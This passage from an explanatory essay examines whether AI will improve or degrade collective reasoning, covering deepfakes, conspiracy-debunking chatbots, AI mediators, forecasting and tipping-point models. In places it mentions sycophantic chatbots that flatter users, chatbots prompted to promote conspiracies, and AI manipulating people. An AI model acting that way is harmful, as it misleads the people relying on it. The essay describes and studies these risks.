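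Liars can exploit such doubt. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a liar gains when real evidence can pass for a fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case from Sudan, where a man named Ardol tweeted that a recording was AI-generated and that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. Investigators established that the recording was authentic. Most people who responded rejected his claim because they thought AI couldn't produce the recording's local slang and inside jokes. Even so, responses to his tweet showed more uncertainty than responses to a tweet about an actual deepfake. As AI gets better at slang and jokes, people will no longer be able to use them to recognize a real recording.

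Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments, published in 2024, with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. These false denials won back more support than apologising or saying nothing did, and they did not reduce participants' trust in the media generally. They worked when participants had read about the scandal, but largely failed when participants had seen it on video. However, the experiments predate cheap, convincing AI video. If people have since become more sceptical of images, as the IPIE's synthesis suggests, false denials may now work better against video than they did then.

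Surveys don't show a sudden collapse of trust in news since chatbots arrived. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey of dozens of countries, the share of people who trust most news most of the time was 40% in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the United States, Gallup found that trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to a record low of 28% in 2025. But it was already down to 32% in 2016, so AI can't have caused most of the decline. These surveys don't measure how much of that trust was warranted.

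Specialists are gloomier. When the IPIE surveyed 470 researchers in May and June 2026, 76% were pessimistic about whether the information environment would improve. More of them saw the lack of accountability of digital platforms (78%) and polarisation (69%) as threats than generative AI (47%).

### Was supply ever the limit?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that the internet already held far more falsehoods than anyone could read, and that most people saw few of them. A small minority consumed most of the misinformation, often because it suited their politics or their distrust of institutions. They therefore expected more of it to change little unless demand grew or it reached more people. They also doubted that better fakes or personalised messages would make much difference, since crude fakes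 already worked on those who wanted to believe them.

Their argument has held up well in elections. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that researchers studying the 2024 elections found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated content had changed a major result, though they worried about its effect on trust. Personalising messages has also added little to their persuasiveness in experiments.

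Full Fact, a British charity, reports in *What's the harm?* that confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24% of the British fact checks it covers, up from 8% a year earlier, though this partly reflects what fact-checkers choose to investigate. Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed 112 such items from January 2025 to March 2026. They judged that 46 could contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest or financial loss, and that 66 had little or no such potential. Those 66 included more than half of the items with over a million views, which supports the sceptics.

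But a falsehood with a small audience can still matter if it reaches someone with power. Full Fact also found that a fake video of a Member of Parliament defecting to Reform UK, which had far fewer views, came up in Prime Minister's Questions.

The argument is now weaker for AI search. In 2023 people mostly came across misinformation on sites and feeds they had chosen, so their tastes limited how much they saw. Now someone who wants accurate information can get a falsehood in answer to an ordinary question, as Ray did when she looked for news about her profession and got an invented update. Google defended the hot-dog result by saying that hardly anyone would search for such a thing. That is fair in that case, and if data voids only ever concern trivia, the sceptics are still mostly right.

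However, the early hours of an emergency are also a data void, in which millions of people ask the same question before anyone has a reliable answer. In March 2026, while Google was still rolling out a real update, Ray found several AI-written articles that claimed to list its winners and losers, but none of them named any sites.

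## How could AI make collective reasoning better?

A chatbot that can find twenty arguments for a false claim can usually find good arguments against it too, and can go through them with anyone who asks. AI could also help groups settle disagreements and help officials forecast events.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that facts had rarely changed conspiracy theorists' minds because the facts offered were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory and have particular reasons for it, which a standard rebuttal doesn't address. Many psychologists have instead thought that facts rarely work because the theory meets a need, such as feeling in control or belonging to a special group.

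Researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group discussed something unrelated with it. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. After the conversation, 27% of the people who had the debate were below the midpoint of the scale, against 2% of the control group. In a second experiment, the difference in how far belief fell was 12.3 points.

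Two months after the first experiment, belief had not detectably recovered. The effect was much more durable than that of the political conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues. The debate also reduced belief among people who called the theory extremely important to them, though the difference was only about 6 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

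In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules described in the paper didn't match those used in the published analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The main result is still a fall of about 20% that lasted two months, but the figures given above for each experiment come from the original analysis and may change slightly.

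Other experiments make it unlikely that the result was an artefact of those errors. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced it twice, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In *Just the facts*, the original team tested eight variations of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of them. It seems to depend mainly on relevant facts. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method also works when people take the AI for a human, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the AI as a neutral machine. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues got similar results with beliefs that have survived for centuries, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

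Old conspiracy theories are easier to rebut because people have been collecting counterarguments for decades. The team therefore tested the chatbot again in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when even investigators knew little. Among 1,514 people who suspected a conspiracy, a conversation with the chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. A fact sheet with 15 referenced items lowered it far less. When evidence was scarce, the chatbot spent more of the conversation on the dangers of jumping to conclusions. This is encouraging for the early hours of an emergency, when any AI would have few facts to find.

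AI can also prepare people for a rumour before they meet it. In an experiment with 4,293 American voters before the 2024 election (WashU, 2026), some read a short AI-written article about a false claim, such as one about voting machines, and then everyone read an article promoting the claim. The AI-written article lowered confidence in the claim by 0.55 points on a ten-point scale, and part of the effect remained a week later. Once experts had refined the AI's instructions, the articles worked as well without further human review, so officials could answer many new rumours quickly.

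The obstacle is reaching enough believers. If one believer in twenty had a debate like those in Costello's first experiment, and it worked as well, only about one believer in eighty would move below the midpoint of the belief scale because of it. Those who volunteered might also be the least committed. Similar conversations can also strengthen belief in a conspiracy when someone tells the model to argue for it, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

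### Helping groups agree

In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments in *Science* on an AI mediator. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from open discussion among equals.

A few people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick one. The participants then criticise that draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

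Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Group members' views also moved closer together by about eight percentage points on average, which is roughly equivalent to four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly split question, making it 54 to 46. The most successful statements kept the majority's position but included the objections of those who disagreed. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population.

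The machine doesn't check facts. Victorian doctors who blamed scurvy on tainted meat would have received a clear and fair statement of their mistaken view. Participants also wrote to the machine and never argued with each other, and nothing they agreed on was binding. People with jobs or land at stake may be less willing to change their positions. A preference of 56% is also modest, so the main attraction is cost, because the software could serve thousands of groups at once.

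Good deliberation has always been limited to small groups. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, while public consultations reach many more people but produce little real exchange. They propose using AI to summarise what thousands of people have written, prompt participants to reflect, and keep discussions civil, while humans make the decisions.

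They also warn that AI summaries often under-represent minority views. This could be a serious flaw for a society trying to notice dangers. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a plan for a chemical plant, and 20 of them are engineers who point out the same faulty valve. A summary of the ten most common opinions would leave the valve out, while someone reading every comment might have noticed it at the first mention. A summary meant to find warnings has to look for claims that would matter if true, however few people make them.

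### Forecasting

Forecasters are unusually easy to grade. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

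In early 2024, AI forecasters were well behind groups of people. ctwardy's *The greatest of these is Search* summarises tests by Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley, in which lower scores are better. GPT-4 alone scored 0.208, a system with news search and extra training scored 0.179, and the average of a human crowd scored 0.149. Expert forecasters were still ahead of the best language models in 2025.

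In September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events, and its cups rank entrants on questions whose answers are mostly known within months. A year earlier, the best AI entrant in the summer cup came eighth.

The winner of a single forecasting tournament may not be the best forecaster in it, because luck affects the result. If 50 of 500 equally skilled entrants were AI systems, an AI would come first in about one season in ten by chance. Repeated high places would be better evidence of skill. But the AI systems of 2024 would have been very unlikely to come first even by luck.

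Inexpensive AI forecasts could help a society at several steps between noticing a danger and correcting a mistake. A health ministry could get an updated probability every morning for each of 500 outbreaks, which no panel of experts could supply, and keep a public record of how often the forecasts were right. That record would give people a reason to trust the forecasts even if they didn't trust the ministry. However, Metaculus questions come with clear wording and a deadline, whereas someone first has to think of asking about a danger, and the ministry still has to act on the answer.

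### Do chatbots pull people towards the experts?

Hundreds of millions of people already ask chatbots about the world. In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch published a simulation in the *Financial Times* of how this might affect public opinion. The philosopher Dan Williams and the journalist Dylan Matthews took up the subject the same year, and Kotran credits all three with the idea that chatbots might counteract the polarising effect of social media.

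Kotran's argument starts with how social media and AI companies make money. Social media companies earn more when people keep scrolling, and outrage keeps them scrolling. AI companies want above all to please businesses. Lawyers and bankers need correct answers, so developers have a reason to make their models accurate, and everyone else gets the same models. A person who asks a chatbot about vaccines or taxes should therefore hear something close to what most experts think, whereas a social media feed might show them the angriest post on the subject.

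Enough people use chatbots to matter for collective reasoning. Kotran cites Pew Research Center surveys in which half of American adults had used a chatbot, a quarter used one daily and 42% used them to search for information. He also asked Claude which cold medicine would be safe for someone taking one drug for diabetes and two for blood pressure. An emergency doctor found the answer reasonable, and better than what a patient would probably piece together from medical websites.

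A simulation can measure which way chatbots' answers would push people who start from given views, so it would detect a model whose answers reinforced every extremist's views. But simulated users can't show whether real people would ask those questions, believe the answers, or still believe them after an evening on social media. They also can't show whether people use chatbots instead of their feeds or in addition to them. Kotran's claim, in a piece subtitled "Definitely maybe", covers only people who use chatbots instead of their feeds.

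Evidence from real people is mixed. The conspiracy experiments show that facts from a chatbot can move people away from fringe beliefs, but the researchers had told the model to argue. A chatbot left to please its user may have the opposite effect, as the agreeable one did in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Even if business customers insist on accuracy, AI companies can sell private users a more flattering version.

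Moving towards expert opinion also helps only when the experts are right. In 1975 a well-informed chatbot would have wrongly told millions of patients that stress caused their ulcers. Experts are a better guide than a stranger on most questions, so the average effect could be good. The harm would come on the rare questions where a dissenter is right, which include some of the most important ones. A chatbot could reduce this harm by saying how strong the evidence is and who disagrees, as a good textbook does.

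### Why some researchers expect a net gain

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what would happen if AI took over much of scientific research and compressed a century of progress into a decade. They expect such AI to improve human reasoning overall, though with serious harms along the way.

They argue that AI could check facts and arguments for everyone at once and point out manipulation, including by other AI systems. It could discuss a difficult question for as long as a person wanted, even after a human opponent would have become angry. If a system did well on questions with clear answers, in forecasting or mathematics, people might also trust its advice on questions without them, such as which policies would backfire and perhaps ethical questions. They also assume that people prefer honest and reliable models, so they expect competition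 between developers to favour those models.

The last reason is the weakest, given how well people rate sycophantic chatbots. Buyers can punish dishonesty only if they detect it, which is easy when an AI books the wrong flight and hard when it misjudges a foreign government. The idea that trust will carry over from one subject to another has a similar problem, because an AI, like a person, could be excellent at chess but a poor judge of character.

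MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that once people know AI can argue well for anything, they may sensibly stop listening to arguments, including sound ones. That would undo much of the benefit. Society might ignore an important and unwelcome truth even if research uncovered it. Their optimism therefore depends on people being able to tell which AI deserves to be believed.

Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched tools that could improve collective reasoning. One would trace a claim back to its original source, and another would highlight language that is persuasive but misleading. Readers could look up how often a politician or newspaper has been right, and independent testers would publish scores for how honestly each AI model reasons. Officials could get forecasts and detailed briefings on demand. Forethought thinks collective reasoning could get much better or much worse, partly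 because early changes may reinforce themselves.

Some of these tools require little wisdom from the AI. One reader replied to Forethought that most of the work of finding out what is true is clerical: following references, checking whether a source supports a claim, and noting which pieces of evidence depend on others. An AI could have found, for example, that every website describing Google's imaginary "Perspective" update repeated the same story and that none cited Google. People rarely make such checks because they are tedious, but AI can do them with little human effort.

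The same reader thought motivation was the larger part of the problem. People who feel threatened often say and believe whatever keeps them in good standing with their side, and they won't use a tool that might embarrass it. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* likewise treats making AI better at finding the truth as a separate job from getting people to trust its findings to the right degree.

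### Where AI gets little feedback

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, has raised the most serious objection to these hopes. AI has improved quickly at mathematics and programming, but he sees hardly any progress in subjects where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. He still can't rely on an AI to tell him whether a paper's conclusions are reasonable when he doesn't know the field. Yet the decisions that matter most for avoiding a catastrophe depend on those subjects, which include long-term strategy, philosophy and much of social science.

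The difference comes from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works only for problems where a program can grade the attempts.

| Question | How to check the answer | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Does this computer program work? | Run tests on it | Seconds |
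| Is this formal proof valid? | Run a proof checker | Seconds to minutes |
| Will parliament pass the bill by March? | Wait | Months |
| Would this treaty make war less likely over twenty years? | Compare two futures, only one of which will happen | Decades, and even then uncertain |
| Is this a good account of what makes a life go well? | No agreed test | Unknown |

For the last two questions, developers mostly have to rely on people's ratings, which could make a model more convincing without making it wiser. Dai counts manipulation among the fields where feedback is fast and easy to get.

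Uneven progress could leave a society worse off even if AI improved every subject. Suppose new technologies create one serious danger a year, and a government's advisers can properly assess two. If AI then speeds up technology tenfold but only doubles the number of dangers the advisers can assess, they will face ten a year and assess four, leaving six unexamined. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a related point by comparing a tenfold acceleration to living through the past century's technological change at its usual pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

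The objection is weaker for tools that don't need good judgement about strategy, such as clerical tools and a mediator that helps people agree on a statement. If AI checked references for an expert who spends half the week doing it, the expert would have more time for the part of the work that AI does badly. This helps only if the expert uses the time that way, and the film-trivia experiments suggest that people often accept an AI's answer when they should be thinking.

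Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* accepts much of Dai's concern. It rates forecasting as fairly safe to improve with automated research, because forecasts can be checked against events, and conceptual research as the most worrying case. But it argues that most tools can become useful before the lack of a clear test limits them, since present models already give generally sensible answers. For harder subjects, it suggests collecting examples of good human judgement now, recording how researchers work through a problem, and looking for training methods that could be expected to lead to the truth. Forethought says it has no clear picture of the solution.

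Others expect the gap to narrow by itself as models get better at noticing errors in their own reasoning, a skill that should help in philosophy as well as in programming. This hope is reasonable, but a model also needs some evidence that it has made an error, and such evidence is scarce in subjects like philosophy.

Forecasting might give AI quick feedback on social science. Developers could train a model only on text written before 2015, ask it thousands of questions about 2016, and mark the answers at once. Many of the questions would concern wars, elections and economic policy. This should improve the model's judgement about events that happen often, but catastrophes are too rare to provide much feedback. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year, there would be a 55% chance of going thirty years without one, and at 4% a year the chance would still be 29%. Thirty years without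 a catastrophe would therefore favour a forecast of 2% over one of 4% by less than two to one.

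## Why is the direction so hard to predict over decades?

The evidence on AI's effects comes in units that can't be added together, such as points on an opinion scale, the fraction of problems solved and the number of polyps found. Most of it covers only minutes or months. Predicting whether a society will reason better or worse in thirty years requires weighing these effects against one another and guessing how each will grow as AI changes. Five separate problems make this difficult, some more than others.

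### Large effects that nearly cancel

Suppose we estimate that over a decade AI will improve collective reasoning by 10 units, through better research and fact-checking, and damage it by 9 units, through manipulation and lost skills. The estimated net gain is 1 unit. If the true damage is 12% larger than the estimate, the net effect is a loss. Few forecasts about society over a decade have a typical error as low as 20%. Even if both of these estimates did, and their errors were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the net effect is harmful.

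But errors in estimating the benefits and the damage are likely to change the sign of the net effect only if the two are close in size, and nobody knows whether they are. If the benefits were 10 and the damage 3, errors of 20% would almost never change the sign.

The errors may not be independent either. Talking people out of conspiracy theories takes much the same skill as talking people into them, so a more capable chatbot could do both more effectively. The direction of the overall effect would then depend more on what people use AI for than on how capable it becomes. That use is also hard to forecast, because it depends on decisions that developers, governments and users haven't made yet.

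### When change feeds on itself

The better a society reasons, the better it recognises which tools and sources help it reason, so it can keep improving. A society that reasons badly chooses its tools badly, and some of its members may profit from the confusion. Forethought concludes that small early differences could therefore grow very large. It cites the Scientific Revolution as an example of an upward spiral, and cults that make members cut off relatives who question the group as an example of a downward one. AI adds more feedback loops, because developers train new models partly on what old ones wrote, and early chatbots shape what customers expect, which affects what companies find worthwhile to build.

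Several forces have kept past societies from reasoning extremely well or extremely badly. A propaganda ministry needs many willing staff, and the more it distorts, the more opposition it provokes. When public debate is healthy, people stop putting effort into protecting it. When people lose trust in a source, they invent new ways of checking claims, and liars respond to better checks by becoming subtler. People can also compare what they hear with what they see for themselves or with what another country reports.

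Forethought expects AI to weaken these brakes, because machines can replace the willing staff and people adapt only at human speed. It suspects the brakes may fail more easily when a society's reasoning is getting worse. For example, employees could drift into separate bubbles of AI-filtered news before their employer noticed or had any authority to intervene. When reasoning is improving, liars would adapt to better tools, but some tools would keep working because the record of where a claim came from is hard to fake.

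The argument is plausible, but its historical examples are a biased sample, because historians give names to the spirals that kept going and few people remember the many improvements and deceptions that faded after a few years.

### A toy society with a tipping point

A small model shows what self-reinforcement would mean for forecasting. Let *E* be the quality of a society's reasoning, from 0 to 1, and let it change at this rate:

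*yearly change in E = 0.4 × E × (1 − E) × (E − 0.5)*

Above 0.5 the last factor is positive, so *E* rises. Below 0.5 it is negative, so *E* falls. The other factors slow the change near 0 and 1. This makes 0.5 a tipping point, and two societies that start on either side of it will drift apart:

| Years | Society A | Society B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.514 | 0.486 | 0.03 |
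| 20 | 0.537 | 0.463 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.598 | 0.402 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.97 |

Near the tipping point the gap grows by about 10% a year, and continuous compounding multiplies it about twentyfold in thirty years. (If *E* changes only once a year, in a single step, the gap after thirty years is about 0.17.)

A forecaster would have to measure *E* very precisely to tell these two societies apart at the start. If measurements had a typical error of 0.05, a society that scored 0.52 would have about a one-in-three chance of being below the tipping point. In the model, the future is hard to predict only near that point. Two societies that started at 0.80 and 0.81 would both be at about 0.999 after thirty years.

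Real societies may not behave like this. In the formula, nothing from outside affects *E*, and *E* falls by at most about 0.019 a year. If schools, laboratories and everyday contact with reality added 0.03 a year whatever else was happening, no starting point would lead to the bottom. Countries also help each other recover. After twelve years of Nazi propaganda, West Germany had a free press within a few years of 1945, with help from the occupying powers. A single number also can't show a country getting better at science while it gets worse at agreeing on anything. Nobody has shown that a real society's reasoning has a tipping point.

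### Two formal models of people and AI

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model how human ability, the quality of the data people and AI produce, and the capability of AI models affect one another. More able people produce better data, which makes better models. But the more thinking people hand over to AI, the more their own ability decays and the more machine-written text enters the data. In the simulations, all three quantities grow when reliance on AI is light. Moderate reliance, with outside support such as education, leads to a stable state in between. Under heavy reliance, human ability and data quality decline, and the AI settles into a low-diversity state. Wu and colleagues describe a critical level of reliance beyond which the good state is no longer stable, which would be a tipping point.

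Their equations don't produce one, however. The equation for human ability, *H*, is:

*rate of change in H = a(1 − u) − b × u × H + r*

Here *u* is the degree to which people hand their thinking to AI, *r* is outside help, and *a* and *b* set the speeds of learning and decay. For any fixed *u* above zero, *H* and the other two quantities each have a single resting level to which they always return. With *a* and *b* at 1 and no outside help, *H* settles at 4 when *u* is 0.2, at 1 when *u* is 0.5 and at 0.25 when *u* is 0.8. More reliance makes things steadily worse without causing a sudden collapse, and people who went back to relying on AI less would recover.

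A tipping point could appear if people relied on AI more as their ability shrank. This is plausible, since someone who can't do a task needs more help with it, but in the published model the researchers choose the level of reliance, *u*, themselves. Wu and colleagues call their work conceptual and have not tested it on data.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, do derive a threshold. In their model, a group of people try to estimate some quantity, each from their own imperfect measurements. They tell an AI what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat this as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, pass the result back to the AI, and count it again. If there are *n* people, the AI gives each of them a trust of *λ₁*, and each of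 them gives the AI a trust of *λ₂*, the group settles on a wrong answer when:

*n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1*

A trust of 1 means giving the other's belief as much credit as one's own. Among 100 people, a trust of 0.11 in each direction is enough to lock in an error, while at 0.09 the group finds the truth. Above the threshold, the weight of the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so before long nothing new can change anyone's mind.

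The threshold is this low only if the AI trusts each person as much in a large group as in a small one. If the AI divided its trust equally, giving each of the 100 people 0.01, the group would lock in an error only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. The theorem also doesn't show how wrong the group will be. Random errors in 100 people's early measurements would mostly cancel, so the group might settle very close to the truth. A shared error, such as a false report that everyone had read, would push the group further from it.

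Qiu and colleagues also checked whether ideas about morality, politics and religion became less varied over a year of ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 users. Variety fell over time among conversations with GPT-4 but rose among those with GPT-3.5. At all three dates they could test, the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of the model. A feedback loop could cause this, but so could any other difference between the versions. When they followed the most active users individually, the decline on their main measure was small enough to be due to chance. They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know how the loop interacts with influences that counteract it, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions.

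### Still arguing about social media

If these loops exist, good measurements might show early which way a society is moving. But researchers have had well over fifteen years to measure this for social media, and still disagree about the direction.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles on digital media and democracy. People who used digital media more tended to take part in politics more and often knew more about it. They also tended to trust institutions less and be more polarised, and greater use was associated with more support for populists. The benefits appeared more often in emerging democracies and autocracies, and the harms appeared more often in established democracies. Only 24 of the articles gave causal evidence.

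Even when researchers agree about an effect, they may disagree about whether it is good. In Malaysia, internet access reduced support for an authoritarian government, perhaps because people were better informed.

During the American election of 2020, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on some of the largest experiments so far on how feeds affect political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of those an algorithm had picked. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content, but after three months their polarisation and political knowledge had not changed significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content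 from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023) concluded from these studies that changing feeds has limits as a way to reduce polarisation.

In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged the experiments' comparison, pointing out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study. The algorithm may therefore have shown users less misinformation than usual.

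Experiments in which people give up Facebook have also produced mixed results. As Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) recount in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, people who left for a month in 2018 ended up with less accurate political knowledge. In a 2020 experiment, people who left knew less about current events but were better at telling true claims from false ones. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a French experiment during the 2022 presidential election, also found that leaving reduced people's knowledge of the news. Li and colleagues tracked what Americans did online during the 2020 election and part of the Covid-19 pandemic, and found no significant link between time on four platforms and a worse ability to tell true claims from false ones.

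Together these studies are good evidence that most users' beliefs don't depend heavily on how their feed works or how long they spend on it. They are much weaker evidence about what social media has done to whole societies. Suppose it has lowered everyone's trust in politicians by 10 points over fifteen years, because it rewards politicians for insulting each other. Someone who tries a different feed for three months still has the same politicians, so their trust stays where it was. An experiment comparing the two feeds would find no effect, even though social media had caused the 10-point drop.

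Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, say the role of algorithms in shaping which political content people see is still contested. Their 323 tests with artificial accounts found that TikTok treated accounts with Republican and Democratic interests differently, but such tests can't show whether the feed changes people's views. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests a self-reinforcing loop in which Democrats reply to posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more of those posts, but the researchers have not yet tested this explanation.

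AI will probably be harder to study than social media. Conversations with chatbots are mostly private, unlike many social media posts. Chatbots also reached much of the world almost at once, which leaves few late adopters for comparison. Guess and colleagues published their results almost three years after the election they studied, and a chatbot would have gone through several versions in that time.

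### What earlier forecasters missed

In 2018 a group of AI researchers bet on whether, by the end of the year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get two million views before anyone exposed it. No deepfake did, and similar warnings about the 2020 and 2024 elections also mostly did not come true.

Deepfakes did serious harm outside elections. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornographic, generally made without the consent of the women in them. In 2024 criminals used a fake video meeting to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. The forecasters who worried about elections correctly predicted that the technology would become cheap and convincing, but they focused on the wrong victims, even though sexual abuse was already its main use.

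Other forecasts were more accurate. Chesney and Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend", also warned early about sexual exploitation. So careful people could list the main harms in advance, but not say how large each would be. Some failed forecasts may also have done good, if they led newsrooms and platforms to take precautions.

Over longer periods, even whether an effect seems good or bad can depend on when someone judges it. Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, and the Church was an early customer, ordering printed indulgences in large numbers. In 1517 Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences, and printers spread his criticism across Germany within months. Over the next century and a half, printers published books by both astronomers and witch-hunters, and Europe fought devastating religious wars. An observer in 1480 would have had thirty years of evidence about printing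 but seen almost none of this. Printing's effect on collective reasoning might have looked minor in 1480, terrible in 1630 and excellent in 1780.

Guglielmo Marconi, who pioneered radio, predicted in 1912 that it would make war impossible. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues note that in the Second World War, Nazi Germany used radio for propaganda and the BBC used it to help the resistance. Broadcasters in Rwanda incited people to massacre the Tutsi minority in 1994, and a radio soap opera later reduced prejudice between the same groups in a year-long experiment.

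In Germany, radio's effect on support for the Nazis reversed within months. Maja Adena and colleagues found in 2015 that while the Weimar government controlled political broadcasts, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with good radio reception. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and the Nazis took over the broadcasts, radio increased support for them. Someone could have correctly predicted how many German homes would have a radio in 1933 without knowing whether radio would help or hurt the Nazis.

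Three technologies are a small sample. AI is also spreading much faster than printing did, so its effects may appear sooner. But the German case suggests that predicting AI's effects also requires predicting who will control it.

### If AI does most of the reasoning

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns people who use AI. Forethought expects the outcome to depend increasingly on how well AI systems themselves reason, but does not cover that subject because the forces involved could be quite different. Today, an official might ask a chatbot to summarise ten reports. In twenty years, one AI system might detect a problem, others might gather the evidence and compare possible responses, and the official might only approve the result.

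Suppose AI does 80% of the reasoning behind important decisions and people do the rest. If the quality of human reasoning fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the average quality would fall by only 0.04. But if nobody knew whether the quality of AI reasoning would be 0.5 or 0.9, the average would be uncertain by 0.32. Even a perfect forecast of human skills would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about the average unresolved.

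This overstates the point, because people and AI systems don't reason separately. People choose which systems to use, and somebody has to notice when a system is wrong. Someone with poor judgement may hand decisions to a bad system and never find out that it's bad. The problem also grows as forecasts get longer. If AI takes over slowly, evidence about people could remain a fair guide for ten years or more, but nobody knows how fast the change will come.

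Of the five problems, this one and the difficulty of measurement seem the most serious. Near-cancellation and tipping points may or may not be real, but existing studies can't measure effects on whole societies or the behaviour of AI systems that don't exist yet.

### Better reasoning might not mean less danger

Even a correct forecast of how well a society will reason would not be enough to predict how safe it will be. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tonnes. The British government took them seriously, other scientists checked their work, and within five years the United States had built the bomb. People noticed something important, agreed on it and acted, and in doing so they created a new way to cause a global catastrophe.

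The thirty-year model of catastrophic risk assumed a 2% chance each year of a serious danger and that society would mishandle 10% of these dangers, which gave a risk of 5.8%. If better reasoning cut the mishandled share to 5% and changed nothing else, the risk would fall to about 3%. But if it also sped up research enough to raise the yearly chance of a new danger to 5%, the risk would be 7.2%, higher than the original 5.8%.

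The direction also depends on whose reasoning improves. Governments are sometimes cautious because they don't know how a rival will respond, and one that could predict this accurately might attack when it would otherwise have held back. Forethought raises the possibility that an elite could keep good information for itself and deliberately leave everyone else confused. Even if everyone reasoned better, some dangers would remain. Two countries that both understand the risks of an arms race may still enter one, much as well-informed depositors may join a run on a sound bank.

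One can reasonably argue that the benefits of better collective reasoning will usually outweigh the dangers. AI already speeds up technical subjects, where answers are easy to check, so new dangers will probably arrive whether or not collective judgement improves. Better judgement would mostly affect how many of them society mishandles. This is a reason to improve judgement and early warning, but not every kind of reasoning, because some improvements would directly help people develop more dangerous technology.

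### Acting without knowing the sign

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that when nobody can predict whether an action will help, only some kinds of ignorance remove the reason to take it.

Someone who helps an old woman across a road delays other people by a few seconds, which affects who meets whom and which children they conceive. One result might be an extra murderous dictator in the next century, but not helping her might have the same result. With no reason to think either more likely, a person should give the two possibilities equal weight, so they cancel in a comparison of expected value. The actual consequences don't cancel, because random effects build up. A hundred times as many would typically produce a total about ten times as large. But since these effects are as likely to be good as bad, they give no reason to prefer either choice, and the person can decide based on the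 old woman's safety.

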